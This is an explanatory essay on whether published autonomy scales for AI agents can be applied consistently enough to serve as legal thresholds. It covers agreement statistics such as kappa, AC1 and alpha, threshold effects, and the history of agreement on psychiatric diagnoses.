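# Can AI agent autonomy be classified reliably enough to regulate by?

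## Autonomy scales for AI agents and what regulators would use them for

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions towards a goal with limited human direction. Agents write software, browse the web and run business processes, and they differ in how much they do before a person steps in. Researchers have published several scales that sort agents into autonomy levels, based on the extent to which they decide and act without human involvement. Some proposals would have regulators attach duties, liability or certificates to these levels. For that to work, different assessors (the people, bodies or models that assign the levels) have to give the same agent the same level.

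*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposed a five-level scale on which a level 3 agent gives the user its plan to review, while a level 4 agent only displays the plan and returns to the user for passwords, approvals and problems it cannot solve. A coding agent that fixes a fault in a company's billing software could reasonably be placed at either level. It reads the code, writes a plan and shows the plan on screen beside a box for comments. If nobody comments, it edits the files, runs the tests, and stops only to ask permission before it touches the live database. An assessor who gives weight to the comment box will choose level 3, while one who notices that the agent does not wait for comments will choose level 4.

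If a statute required independent testing from level 4 upwards, the two assessors would disagree about whether the developer could legally release the agent without that testing. Two firms with near-identical products could receive opposite decisions, and a developer who wanted the lower level could look for a lenient assessor or add a comment box.

### Agent, autonomy, reliability, validity

The word "agent" has no settled technical meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, which describes what the user gets (systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf"), with Anthropic's, which describes how the software works (whether a language model directs its own process and tool use). *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science and draws four properties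 from them: autonomy, efficacy (the power to affect an environment), goal complexity and generality.

Definitions of autonomy also differ. Feng and colleagues define it as the extent to which developers design an agent to run without its user. This makes autonomy a design choice, so a very capable agent that must ask before every action has little of it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe it as a capacity to act without outside direction, which sounds more like a trait of the system. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention. In their example, an agent that can use only a calculator but processes figures in the background all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy.

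Reliability means consistent labelling. Inter-rater reliability is how consistently different assessors give the same case the same label. Statisticians often measure it with kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Test-retest reliability is how consistently a case gets the same label when it is assessed again. Validity, by contrast, is how well the label captures what it is meant to capture, such as risk or loss of human control.

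A label can be reliable without being valid. If a rule set an agent's level by counting its requests for approval, assessors would agree perfectly. Yet users often tire of such requests and approve them unread, and an agent whose user does this is hardly under more control than one that never asks for approval. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes the same problem in agent testing, where judges can agree completely on scores from a simulator that misrepresents how some users speak. But a label must be reliable to be valid. If assessors place the same agent at three different levels, its label cannot track risk, however well designed the scale is.

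Gaps in the evidence assessors use can also weaken validity. Caban cites a mapping of 194,955 benchmark questions onto the EU AI Act's taxonomy of model capabilities, in which none of the questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. An assessor who relied only on public test scores would have no information about these abilities, which matter most for loss of control.

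### Three ladders

Autonomy scales are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces them to the ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised in the 1970s for remotely operated undersea machines. Later versions covered aircraft, ships, surgical robots and cars.

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the user's role. They illustrate the levels with a single agent, whose model and tools stay constant, and a single request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and asks the agent for search terms, summaries or code completions. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who edits the plan and divides the tasks with the agent and can take over the agent's share at any time. At level 3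 the agent leads and the user is a consultant, who supplies preferences and expertise and can pause the work but may be unable to take over. At level 4 the user is an approver, who is involved only when the agent meets an obstacle or needs a signature. At level 5 the user is an observer, who has an activity log and an emergency off-switch.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) names its autonomy levels after the role of the AI. The levels are loosely tied to capability, since better models "unlock" higher levels, but designers may prefer a lower one. One example of level 2 is using a code-generating model to speed up programming.

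The third scale, from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, adapts the six levels engineers use for driving automation. It ranks each system by the share of tasks it can perform and the oversight that remains with its "principal", the person or body it acts for.

| Level | Feng and colleagues: the user is | Morris and colleagues: the AI is | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: the system performs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (no such level) | absent | only what the principal dictates |
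| 1 | an operator | a tool | a single automated task |
| 2 | a collaborator | a consultant | a range of tasks, with the principal ready to take control |
| 3 | a consultant | a collaborator | most tasks, with the principal's input on critical decisions |
| 4 | an approver | an expert | all tasks, in certain circumstances |
| 5 | an observer | an agent | all tasks, without oversight or control |

Morris and colleagues' scheme and Feng and colleagues' scheme both use the terms "consultant" and "collaborator", but in opposite order and for opposite parties. In Morris and colleagues' scheme, a consultant is an AI that takes a substantive role only when a human calls on it. This is level 2, below collaborator. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the consultant is the human the agent calls on, and the level is 3, above collaborator. A rule for "consultant-level agents" would cover a chatbot that summarises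 documents on request under the first scheme, and an agent that runs a long project and checks in now and then under the second.

### What the levels measure

Level numbers do not translate between scales either. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used agents, included only systems with at least "intermediate autonomy", which is level 3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale. It equated this with level 2 on Feng's scale. Feng is an author of both works, so the conversion is about as authoritative as it could be, but it is still open to dispute. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's level 3 describes a system that does most tasks alone and needs a human for critical decisions. That sounds at least as much like Feng's level 3, or even level 4, as like Feng's level 2, a partnership in which both sides plan and execute.

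The mismatch arises because the scales measure different things. Feng's scale concerns who plans, who approves and who can intervene, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's concerns how much of the work the system can do. On Mirsky's scale, an agent at level 3 differs from one at level 2 in recognising when a task exceeds its competence and handing control back unprompted. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) applies Mirsky's scale to agents that send email, manage files and execute commands on a computer, and places them at level 2 because they cannot reliably tell when to defer to their owner. Stopping to consult a human moves an agent up Mirsky's scale but keeps it low on Feng's, so an agent that carries on beyond its competence without asking could rank near the bottom of Mirsky's scale and near the top of Feng's.

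A system's capabilities also differ from what its owner permits it to do. The "Allowed Autonomy Level" in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) grades the accountability an organisation will accept for an agent, from A1, where the agent acts only when a human invokes it, to A5, where the organisation delegates operational authority to it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) uses two five-level scales, one for autonomy, or how control and review are divided between human and agent, and one for agency, or the agent's reach. It puts reversibility under agency because human approval changes who authorised an action but does not make the action easier to undo. For the coding agent, the permission prompt before a database change is assessed under autonomy, and the existence of a backup under agency. An assessor with a single scale has to combine both into one number without a rule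 for doing so.

### Profiles instead of ladders

One response is to rate the dimensions of autonomy separately. *INSYTE*, a framework by Porter, Calinescu and colleagues in a group centred on the University of York, rates a system from 0 to 5 on eight dimensions and plots the ratings on a radar chart. Two dimensions describe the system's design (how far it works without explicit instructions, and how well it adapts), two its function (the breadth and depth of its tasks), and two its environment (how diverse it is, and how fast it changes). The last two are independence from intervention and independence from oversight.

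One argument against ranking autonomy on a single scale is that each level combines traits that vary separately, so a system with an unusual mix fits no level. A low level can hide risk, because a "level 2" system sounds low-risk even if it works in a fast-changing environment where a human could not catch its errors. The same level can also mean different things in different industries. A human is the fallback for a level 3 car under one automotive scale, but not for a level 3 ship under a maritime one.

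The last two dimensions, intervention and oversight, help classify the coding agent. It needs little intervention while it works, so it scores around 3 or 4 on the first. If an engineer checks every finished job, it scores 3 on oversight, the level at which a human assesses each completed mission. Two assessors who disagreed about a single overall score might accept both of these, because each covers a narrower aspect of autonomy.

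Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also include their autonomy ladder in a broader profile, made from the four properties they found in the definitions. For efficacy, they combine the size of an agent's impact with the kind of environment it acts in: simulated, "mediated" (where it affects the world only through human intermediaries) or physical. An agent of intermediate impact scores E.2 in a simulated environment, E.3 in a mediated one and E.4 in a physical one. The coding agent doesn't clearly fit any of these categories, because it changes a live database without a human intermediary but handles no tangible objects. Assessors would have to stretch one category to fit it, and their scores could differ by two steps depending on which they chose.

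Profiles are harder to assign reliably than single levels. Six levels on each of eight dimensions allow 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, patterns. If two assessors agreed on each dimension 90% of the time, and their disagreements were unrelated, they would produce the same full pattern only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). A regulator could avoid this problem by basing a duty on one or two dimensions and using the rest only for description, but it would have to specify which dimensions it chose and explain why.

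The evaluation of INSYTE also does not settle how far assessors would agree, because it asked only how usable and useful they found the framework. Porter and colleagues had sixteen researchers and practitioners apply it to systems such as robotaxis, medical robots and clinical decision aids, and their answers were favourable. Their comments hint at where assessors might disagree, however. Some found it hard to choose between levels 2 and 3 on certain dimensions, and one could not tell whether the clinician who uses a decision aid counts as part of the system.

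### What a regulator might do with a level

A legal threshold is the point on a scale at which a duty, a ban or a shift of liability begins. Its most basic use is to set which systems a law covers. The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system refers to "varying levels of autonomy" but does not number them. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a critique of AI law in several jurisdictions, calls it a fallacy to treat autonomy as a spectrum, arguing that agents differ from earlier software in architecture rather than degree. On that view, whether a law covers a system would be a yes-or-no question, but assessors would still need to agree on the answer, and they might not.

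Regulators could use autonomy levels to decide which duties apply to agents that a law already covers. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that without gradations, regulators would hold very different agents to one standard, which would burden harmless agents and leave gaps in the regulation of dangerous ones. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts the levels proposed by Feng and colleagues and recommends stricter controls at higher ones. However, the link between level and risk can be weak. Feng and colleagues give the example of a level 5 agent that can earn money alone, which poses much the same risk as a level 4 agent that can do so after one click of approval. A duty that began at level 5 would apply only to the first agent, even if every assessor classified both correctly.

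Courts might use a classification to decide liability. Porter and colleagues suggest that a system's pattern could help show whether its designer should have foreseen a harm. Most of their evaluators saw "some" value in this, but none had a legal background. The developer would rate the agent before release, while the court would rate it after an accident, knowing the outcome. Consistency over time would therefore matter as much as consistency between assessors.

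Feng and colleagues work out certification in more detail than any other use. Under their proposal, a developer would submit an agent to an outside body, perhaps a government institute or a non-profit, with evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The body would run its own tests and issue an "autonomy certificate" stating the agent's maximum level with its current tools and environment. The certificate would need renewal if the agent were given a new tool or used in a new setting. Agents certified at levels 4 and 5 might face closer testing of their long-term planning.

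They suggest finding an agent's level by running it on a set of tasks without help, then adding human involvement round by round until it reaches a pass mark. An agent that passes without help is level 5. This test fits poorly with their own definition, because a weak agent with no channel for user input would fail the unaided round and lose its level 5 label even though its design had not changed. The result would depend on the agent's skill, the tasks and the pass mark as well as on the autonomy its developers had chosen, so two certifiers using different tasks could assign different levels without either making a mistake.

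Finally, regulators could use an autonomy scale to ban the most autonomous agents. Mitchell and colleagues (2025) argue against building such agents in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, where the levels rise as users give less input and developers write less of the code. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system is contained, well aligned and limited in capability. But a legislator who wanted to ban "level 5" agents would have to choose which scale's level 5 to use, because the definitions differ. Feng's level 5 includes an off-switch. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's level 5 has no oversight or control, so an agent with a working off-switch arguably falls outside it. At Morris and colleagues' level 5, an agent is fully autonomous but can judge when to consult a human, and consulting one would place it lower on Feng's scale.

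## How agreement between assessors is measured, and how much a legal threshold needs

A legislature that settles on one scale still has to find out whether assessors apply it in the same way. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of agents to which two assessors give the same label. This share includes agreement by chance. Two assessors who toss coins to sort agents into "low" and "high" autonomy will agree on about half of them. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, reject percent agreement partly for this reason. A score of 100% is clear, but interpreting a lower score requires knowing how often the assessors would have agreed by chance.

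### Kappa and related measures

Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 to correct for chance:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement, the share of cases to which both assessors give the same label. Pe is the expected agreement, the share on which they would match if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as before. Suppose assessor A calls 30% of agents high and assessor B calls 50% high. By chance they would both say "high" for 15% of agents (0.3 × 0.5) and "low" for 35% (0.7 × 0.5), so Pe is 0.50. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.60, which means they achieved 60% of the possible improvement on chance. Kappa is negative when assessors agree less often than chance would predict.

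In this example, B is stricter than A on every agent they disagree about. If they were equally strict, each calling 40% of agents high, and still agreed on 80%, kappa would be slightly lower (0.58). Hayes and Krippendorff criticise kappa for being higher when one assessor is consistently stricter, since that difference is itself evidence of unreliability.

Weighted kappa is for ordered scales. Ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between levels 3 and 4 as just as serious as one between levels 1 and 5. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a weight that grows with its size. It then divides the observed weighted total by the total expected from chance and subtracts the result from 1. In the quadratic version, the weight is the square of the distance between the two levels, so a one-level disagreement counts as 1 and a four-level disagreement as 16. Cicchetti and Fleiss, in *Comparison of the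 Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa*, concluded from simulations that weighted kappa is the appropriate statistic for ordinal scales.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to several assessors by comparing them in pairs. If three of five assessors place an agent at level 3 and two place it at level 4, four of the ten possible pairs match, so agreement on that agent is 0.40. The average over all agents is Po. To calculate Pe, the analyst pools everyone's labels, squares each label's share and adds the squares (Gwet, 2008, *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*). Fleiss' kappa treats assessors as interchangeable, which suits a system where any accredited body might receive any agent, but it ignores the order of the levels.

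Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible of these measures because it allows any number of assessors, tolerates missing ratings and works with both ordered and unordered labels. It equals 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected if the labels were unrelated to the cases. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which four people rate 12 items and 7 of the 48 possible ratings are missing. Alpha is 0.743 if the labels are treated as unordered categories and 0.815 if they are treated as ranks. Tolerating missing ratings is useful for AI agents because few bodies would assess every agent on the market.

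### When high-autonomy agents are rare

All these measures depend on the mix of cases as well as on the assessors. Suppose two assessors sort 100 agents into low and high autonomy and agree on 80. In a balanced sample, each rates 50 agents high. They agree on 40 high agents and 40 low, expected chance agreement (Pe) is 0.50, and kappa is 0.60.

In a sample of 100 agents where high ratings are rare, each assessor rates only 12 agents high, and just 2 agents are in both groups. Both assessors rate 78 agents low, so observed agreement is again 80%. But the agreement expected by chance, Pe, is now 0.12² + 0.88², or about 0.79, and kappa falls to about 0.05.

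Critics regard such results as a defect in kappa. Feinstein and Cicchetti described the problem in 1990, and it still appears in new research. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of software that extracts legal reasoning from court judgments, had two annotators rate the software's output. They gave identical scores for the form of the summaries 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026), which rated AI models for geographic data, reported a kappa of 0.00 on two attributes, although its raters had agreed on 13 of 14 models for one and all 14 for the other. Nearly every model had received the same score on each attribute.

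Gwet argues that kappa overestimates chance agreement when one label dominates. Its formula treats every rating as a possible guess, but assessors guess only when they are unsure. Someone who gives a spelling checker a low autonomy rating is hardly guessing, so it seems wrong to attribute agreement on such cases to chance.

Gwet's alternative, AC1, keeps the form of kappa but replaces Pe. Gwet assumes that assessors label some cases with certainty and guess the rest, choosing either label with equal probability. Nobody can observe the share of cases they guess, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly they use the two labels, as 4p(1 − p), where p is the average proportion labelled high. Half of the guesses will match by chance, so chance agreement is 2p(1 − p), which can never exceed 0.5. In the rare sample, chance agreement is 0.21 and AC1 is 0.75.

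Vach and Gerke (2023) reply in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* that 2p(1 − p) is also the probability that two independent assessors will disagree. For a given level of agreement, AC1 therefore rises as the labels become more lopsided, even though lopsided labels make agreement easier. If two assessors each label 90% of cases positive, they must agree on at least 80% of them. At that minimum, kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76. The rare sample has the same problem. If each assessor picked 12 of the 100 agents at random and rated them high, they would still agree on about 79 agents, and AC1 would be about 0.73.

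Defenders of kappa also say that a low value in a lopsided sample reflects a real difficulty. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) contrasts Gwet's position with the view of Kraemer and colleagues that high reliability is hard to reach with any measure in a very homogeneous population. de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*, explain this with bathroom scales. An error of half a kilogram barely matters when weighing adults, whose weights differ by tens of kilograms, but it makes the same scales unsuitable for newborn babies.

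De Vet and colleagues nevertheless side with clinicians who dislike kappa, and recommend reporting agreement separately for each label. A doctor wants to know how likely a colleague is to confirm a diagnosis, and kappa does not give that probability. Positive agreement is 2a / (2a + b + c), where a is the number of cases both assessors call positive, b is the number only the first calls positive, and c is the number only the second does. Negative agreement replaces a with the number of cases both call negative.

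| | Balanced sample | Rare sample |
|---|---|---|
| Both assessors say high | 40 | 2 |
| Both say low | 40 | 78 |
| Assessors split | 20 | 20 |
| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| AC1 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Agreement on "high" | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| Agreement on "low" | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Agreement on "high" is the most informative figure in the table for a legal threshold. In the rare sample, when one assessor rated an agent high, there was only a one-in-six chance that the other did too. That would be indefensible if "high" triggered a ban, and kappa reflects the problem while AC1 obscures it. Gwet's own example has a similar weakness. Two raters agree on 94.4% of 125 people, which Gwet takes as a sign of high reliability, but they never place the same person in the less common category. One rater puts two people there, and the other puts five different people there.

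The critics have a stronger argument about stability. If both assessors in the rare sample had rated the same 3 agents high instead of 2, with each still rating 12 high in total, kappa would have risen from 0.05 to 0.15. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations in which AC1 varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa, but also notes that AC1 estimates a different quantity. A regulator would do best to publish the full table of counts, from which anyone can calculate either statistic.

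### Agreement at the legal line

Weighted measures can hide disagreement at a threshold. Suppose two assessors rate the same 100 agents on a five-level scale, and each puts 20 at every level. They agree on every agent at levels 1, 2 and 5. For 20 of the other 40 agents, one assessor chooses level 3 and the other chooses level 4, with each giving the higher level half the time.

The assessors differ by one level in each of the 20 disagreements, so the average squared distance between their ratings is 0.2. Labels assigned at random would give an average of 4, so quadratic-weighted kappa is 1 − 0.2/4 = 0.95. Ordinary kappa, which ignores the order of the levels, is 0.75.

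But if legal duties begin at level 4, a fifth of all agents will be treated differently depending on who assesses them. Both assessors place 30 agents at level 4 or above and 50 below it, and they disagree on the other 20. Observed agreement is 0.80, Pe is 0.52 (0.4² + 0.6²), and kappa at the threshold is about 0.58. This kappa overstates how well the assessors agree on difficult cases, because it includes agents that are easy to place. Among the 40 agents at levels 3 and 4, they agree on half, the rate expected from tossing coins.

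The same ratings would give perfect agreement if the duties began at level 3 or level 5. A scale therefore has no single reliability figure that a legislator can look up before choosing a threshold. Agreement has to be measured at the proposed threshold, and again if the threshold changes.

In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models*, raters scored 20 models, and their largest disagreements were about access and deployment. These were always between levels 2 and 3, and quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.912. The paper treats them as minor differences in calibration, which the raters settled by discussion. That is reasonable for a survey of software, but under a law that took effect at level 3, each of those differences would have decided whether the law applied.

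Hayes and Krippendorff's data show the same problem less neatly. Five observers read 40 newspaper articles about an election and rated how each portrayed the challenger, on a four-point scale from sure loser to likely winner. Alpha is 0.48 if the ratings are treated as unordered categories, but 0.76 if they are treated as ranks, because most disagreements were one step wide. A decision might depend only on whether an article portrayed the challenger as a likely winner. Reducing the published ratings to that distinction gives an alpha of only about 0.43. Dividing the scale at the two lower points instead gives about 0.69 and 0.63. All three are below the 0.76 for the whole scale, and the lowest is at the top of the scale, where ratings were rarest.

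Bans and the strictest duties would usually apply at the top of an autonomy scale. If few agents reach that level, a regulator would face both the rarity problem and the threshold problem.

### Conventional cut-offs

Researchers often interpret kappa with a set of verbal labels that Landis and Koch published in 1977. Altman published a slightly simpler version in 1991.

| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Altman |
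|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor | – |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight | Poor |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial | Good |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect | Very good |

Krippendorff's standards are stricter than Landis and Koch's. Statistics How To's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Estimate* quotes his advice that researchers customarily require an alpha of at least 0.800, and that 0.667 is the lowest conceivable limit where tentative conclusions are acceptable. Landis and Koch would call a kappa of 0.65 "substantial", but Krippendorff would consider an alpha of 0.65 too low even for tentative conclusions.

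These cut-offs are conventions. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged their divisions were arbitrary but thought them a useful guide. Standards also change within a field. *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues, 2026) reports that psychiatrists in the 1970s called only kappas above 0.7 satisfactory, but in later field trials, 0.40 to 0.59 counted as "good".

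The choice of statistic can also change how agreement is rated. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, two raters diagnosing schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. On Landis and Koch's scale, the first value is "moderate" agreement and the second is "substantial". Vach and Gerke argue against applying those labels to AC1 at all, since it is usually higher than kappa. A statute that required "substantial agreement" without naming the statistic would leave that choice open.

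Sampling error also makes it harder to tell whether agreement meets a threshold when the estimate is close to it. For the newspaper ratings, Hayes and Krippendorff estimated a 1% chance that the true alpha was below 0.70 and a 95% chance that it was below 0.80. The ratings would almost certainly meet a standard of 0.70 but fail one of 0.80, and both standards are plausible. The right choice depends, according to *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, on "the use to which the assessment will be put".

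### From the cost of errors to a standard

A regulator can set a standard by considering the consequences of wrong labels. Over-classification imposes a duty on an agent that does not need it, so the developer pays for unnecessary testing or delays a release. The public bears the risk when under-classification exempts an agent that does need the duty.

Disagreement between assessors sets a minimum for the number of errors they make. When two assessors disagree about whether an agent is above a threshold, one of them is wrong, assuming there is a right answer. If they disagree on 20 agents out of 100, they make at least 20 errors between them, an average of at least 10 each. They may make more, because they can also agree on a wrong answer.

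Suppose 40 of 100 agents truly belong above the line. Needless testing costs €50,000 per agent, and each agent that wrongly goes untested causes an average of €200,000 in harm. Every assessor mislabels the same proportion of agents on both sides of the line, and assessors make their errors independently. A regulator who did not trust the classification could test all 100 agents, which would waste €3 million on the 60 that did not need it. Testing none would cause €8 million in harm.

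Classification with an error rate of e would cost €11 million × e, so it is cheaper than testing every agent as long as assessors mislabel fewer than about 27% of agents. Two assessors with that error rate would agree on about 60% of agents, with a kappa of only 0.20. On these figures, classification would break even at a level of agreement that Landis and Koch call "slight".

If each agent that escaped testing caused €2 million in harm instead, testing every agent would still waste €3 million, but classification errors would cost far more. The regulator would then do better to test every agent if assessors mislabeled more than about 3.6% of them. That threshold corresponds to 93% agreement and a kappa of about 0.86. A tenfold increase in the cost of one kind of error therefore raises the required kappa from the bottom of the conventional scale to the top.

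The calculation is crude because errors tend to cluster near the line, where a wrong label may do less harm. An agent just above the line for level 4 is probably about as dangerous as one just below it, so wrongly exempting it from a duty may do little damage. This is a reason to tolerate some disagreement about duties such as registration or extra record-keeping, which impose little burden if misapplied.

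But break-even is a weak standard for a law, because it considers only total costs, not unequal treatment of equivalent agents or developers who look for a lenient assessor. In the five-level example, each assessor places 40 agents at level 4 or above, but they agree on only 30 of them. If developers could consult both assessors and submit the lower rating, only those 30 agents would be regulated, a quarter fewer than under either assessor alone. With more assessors to choose from, more agents could escape regulation.

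A ban, or a shift of liability after an accident, needs much closer agreement than a duty to register, because a wrong label could get a product banned or decide a lawsuit. For these rules, a kappa of at least 0.80 on whether a system crosses the legal threshold seems a sensible minimum, together with high agreement on the label that triggers the penalty. A duty to register could work with much less agreement, particularly if developers could appeal.

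When two equally good assessors disagree about whether an agent belongs above the line, the regulator should usually require testing if under-classification does four times as much harm as over-classification. At that ratio, testing minimises total harm whenever the chance that the agent belongs above the line exceeds one in five, and a split usually suggests a higher chance. In the five-level example, this would bring 50 agents under the testing duty instead of 40. For a ban on products that are mostly harmless, over-classification might be the worse error, and the regulator could require both assessors to agree before it acted.

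### How unreliability limits validity

Unreliable labels also make it harder to find out whether autonomy levels track risk. Suppose that agents truly above the threshold cause accidents in 20% of deployments and the rest in 5%, a fourfold difference. If 40 of 100 agents belong above the threshold and two assessors with independent errors disagree on 20, each assessor mislabels about 11. The accident rate would then be about 18% among agents labelled high and 6% among those labelled low, so the measured difference would be less than threefold.

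If assessors' errors are unrelated to each other and to the outcome, the correlation between a label and any outcome cannot exceed the square root of the label's reliability. Kappa for a two-way split can serve as that reliability when two assessors apply each label at the same rate. A kappa of 0.58 at the legal threshold therefore caps the correlation with accidents at about 0.76, and a kappa of 0.05 caps it at about 0.22. If such labels correlate only weakly with accidents, autonomy could still be strongly related to risk, because the assessors' errors could have hidden the relationship.

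*A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient*, an article on measurement in epidemiology, finds that kappa can indicate validity in this sense in some circumstances, but warns that the errors in paired measurements may not be independent. It is also doubtful that assessors' errors are independent when they classify AI agents. If every assessor relies on the developer's description of an agent, and that description omits what the agent does when nobody answers its requests for approval, they may all choose the same wrong level. Kappa would then be high, and only testing the agent directly would reveal the error.

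## Agreement on psychiatric diagnoses, from the 1950s to 2026

Psychiatrists face much the same task as assessors of AI agents. They match varied cases to categories in a written manual, usually without a laboratory test to settle the diagnosis, and hospitals, insurers and courts act on the label. Since the 1950s, psychiatrists have tested how well they agree with one another. Joseph Fleiss, Robert Spitzer and colleagues developed a form of kappa to measure this agreement, as Regier, Narrow and colleagues (2013) recount in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*.

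### Diagnosis before written criteria

The American Psychiatric Association published the first edition of its *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual* (DSM) in 1952 and the second in 1968. Both described disorders in brief, general paragraphs. According to *Classification of Alcohol Use Disorders* (2003), clinicians judged how closely a patient's symptoms resembled each description.

Hospital records from this period suggested that a diagnosis depended partly on who made it. *Case Identification in Psychiatric Epidemiology* (1962) describes state hospitals where the ratio of manic-depressive to schizophrenic patients among first admissions reversed within five years. The psychiatrist who noticed this blamed changes in staff and policy. In *Psychiatric Orientation and Its Relation to Diagnosis and Treatment* (1959), Benjamin Pasamanick and colleagues compared similar wards in one hospital and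 found that the mix of diagnoses differed between wards and shifted when the ward administrators changed. They complained that diagnosis had become "more or less an adjunct of psychiatric orientation".

Differences in ward statistics may reflect real differences between patients. To avoid this problem, Aaron Beck and colleagues had two psychiatrists independently examine each of 153 patients for *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (1962). The two agreed on the specific diagnosis 54% of the time. When both said they were certain, they agreed 81% of the time, so their doubts were a fair guide to which cases were difficult.

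Beck's psychiatrists also rated each patient's depression on a four-point scale, and 99% of their ratings were within one point of each other. Two people choosing points at random would come that close 62.5% of the time. The 99% figure also doesn't measure how often two psychiatrists would have put a patient on the same side of a dividing line.

The US–UK Diagnostic Project investigated why American hospitals reported far more schizophrenia than British ones, while British hospitals reported more mood disorders. Cooper and colleagues (1969) compared consecutive admissions to one American and one English hospital, and project staff made their own diagnoses of both groups. The project's diagnoses differed less between the two hospitals than the hospitals' own diagnoses did. Part of the gap therefore came from how the two countries used diagnostic terms, although the researchers concluded that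 the patients differed too. Gurland, Fleiss and colleagues (1970), in *Cross-national study of diagnosis of mental disorders*, studied samples from public mental hospitals in New York and London and attributed the difference mainly to the hospital staff. London psychiatrists would have diagnosed manic-depressive illness in many of New York's schizophrenia patients, according to Surís, Holliday and North (2016), in *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders*.

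In the project's most direct test, Kendell, Cooper and colleagues (1971) showed the same videotaped interviews with eight patients, three American and five English, to large audiences of psychiatrists in the eastern United States and the British Isles. The two groups disagreed sharply about some of the patients. The American concept of schizophrenia included part of what British psychiatrists called depression and much of what they called mania, neurosis and personality disorder. A reliability study confined to New York could have missed this difference, because psychiatrists who shared the broader concept might have agreed with each other. Similarly, assessors of AI agents who trained together could agree with each other even if assessors trained elsewhere would classify the same agents differently.

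Spitzer and Fleiss (1974), in *A Re-analysis of the Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis*, recalculated the results of six earlier studies as kappas. Across 18 diagnostic categories, the kappas ranged from 0.10 to 0.90 and averaged 0.52. Spitzer and Fleiss judged reliability satisfactory for only three categories: mental deficiency, organic brain syndrome and alcoholism. They judged it no better than fair for psychosis and schizophrenia, and poor for the rest.

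Kirk and Kutchins, two critics of the manual from social work, argue in *The Myth of the Reliability of DSM* (1994) that these verdicts were a choice. Spitzer and Fleiss applied their labels to overlapping ranges of kappa, so a value of 0.60 could fall under any of them. They could just as well have stressed that psychiatrists had done better than chance in every category. Kirk and Kutchins also point out that Spitzer was about to lead the manual's revision and was already developing the methods that his article with Fleiss presented as a possible solution.

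### Why psychiatrists disagree

Two psychiatrists may reach different diagnoses because they have different information. One may ask about past episodes of mania while the other does not, or the patient may mention hearing voices to only one of them. Psychiatrists with the same information may also apply different criteria, as the videotape audiences did. Or the patient may change between interviews, for example by becoming less depressed.

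A study's design determines which of these causes can affect its results. If two psychiatrists watch the same recording, they have the same information and the patient cannot change between assessments, so they can disagree only about what they notice and how they classify it. If they interview the patient separately, all the causes can affect the results. Agreement is therefore usually higher for recordings and shared interviews than for separate ones, and a kappa means little without knowing how the assessors obtained their information.

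Written criteria directly address only differences in the criteria psychiatrists apply. A rule that symptoms must last two weeks prevents one psychiatrist from requiring a week and another a month, but the patient may still tell them different things. A scripted interview, in which every psychiatrist asks the same questions, reduces differences in information, and a short gap between interviews limits how much the patient's condition can change. Even with all these precautions, a psychiatrist has to judge whether an odd belief amounts to a delusion.

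### Operational criteria and DSM-III

Psychiatrists at Washington University in St. Louis wrote the first widely used set of explicit diagnostic rules. Their 1972 "Feighner criteria", named after the lead author, covered 15 disorders, according to Spitzer. Spitzer's group expanded them into the Research Diagnostic Criteria. Both sets were a basis for DSM-III, which was developed under Spitzer and published by the American Psychiatric Association in 1980.

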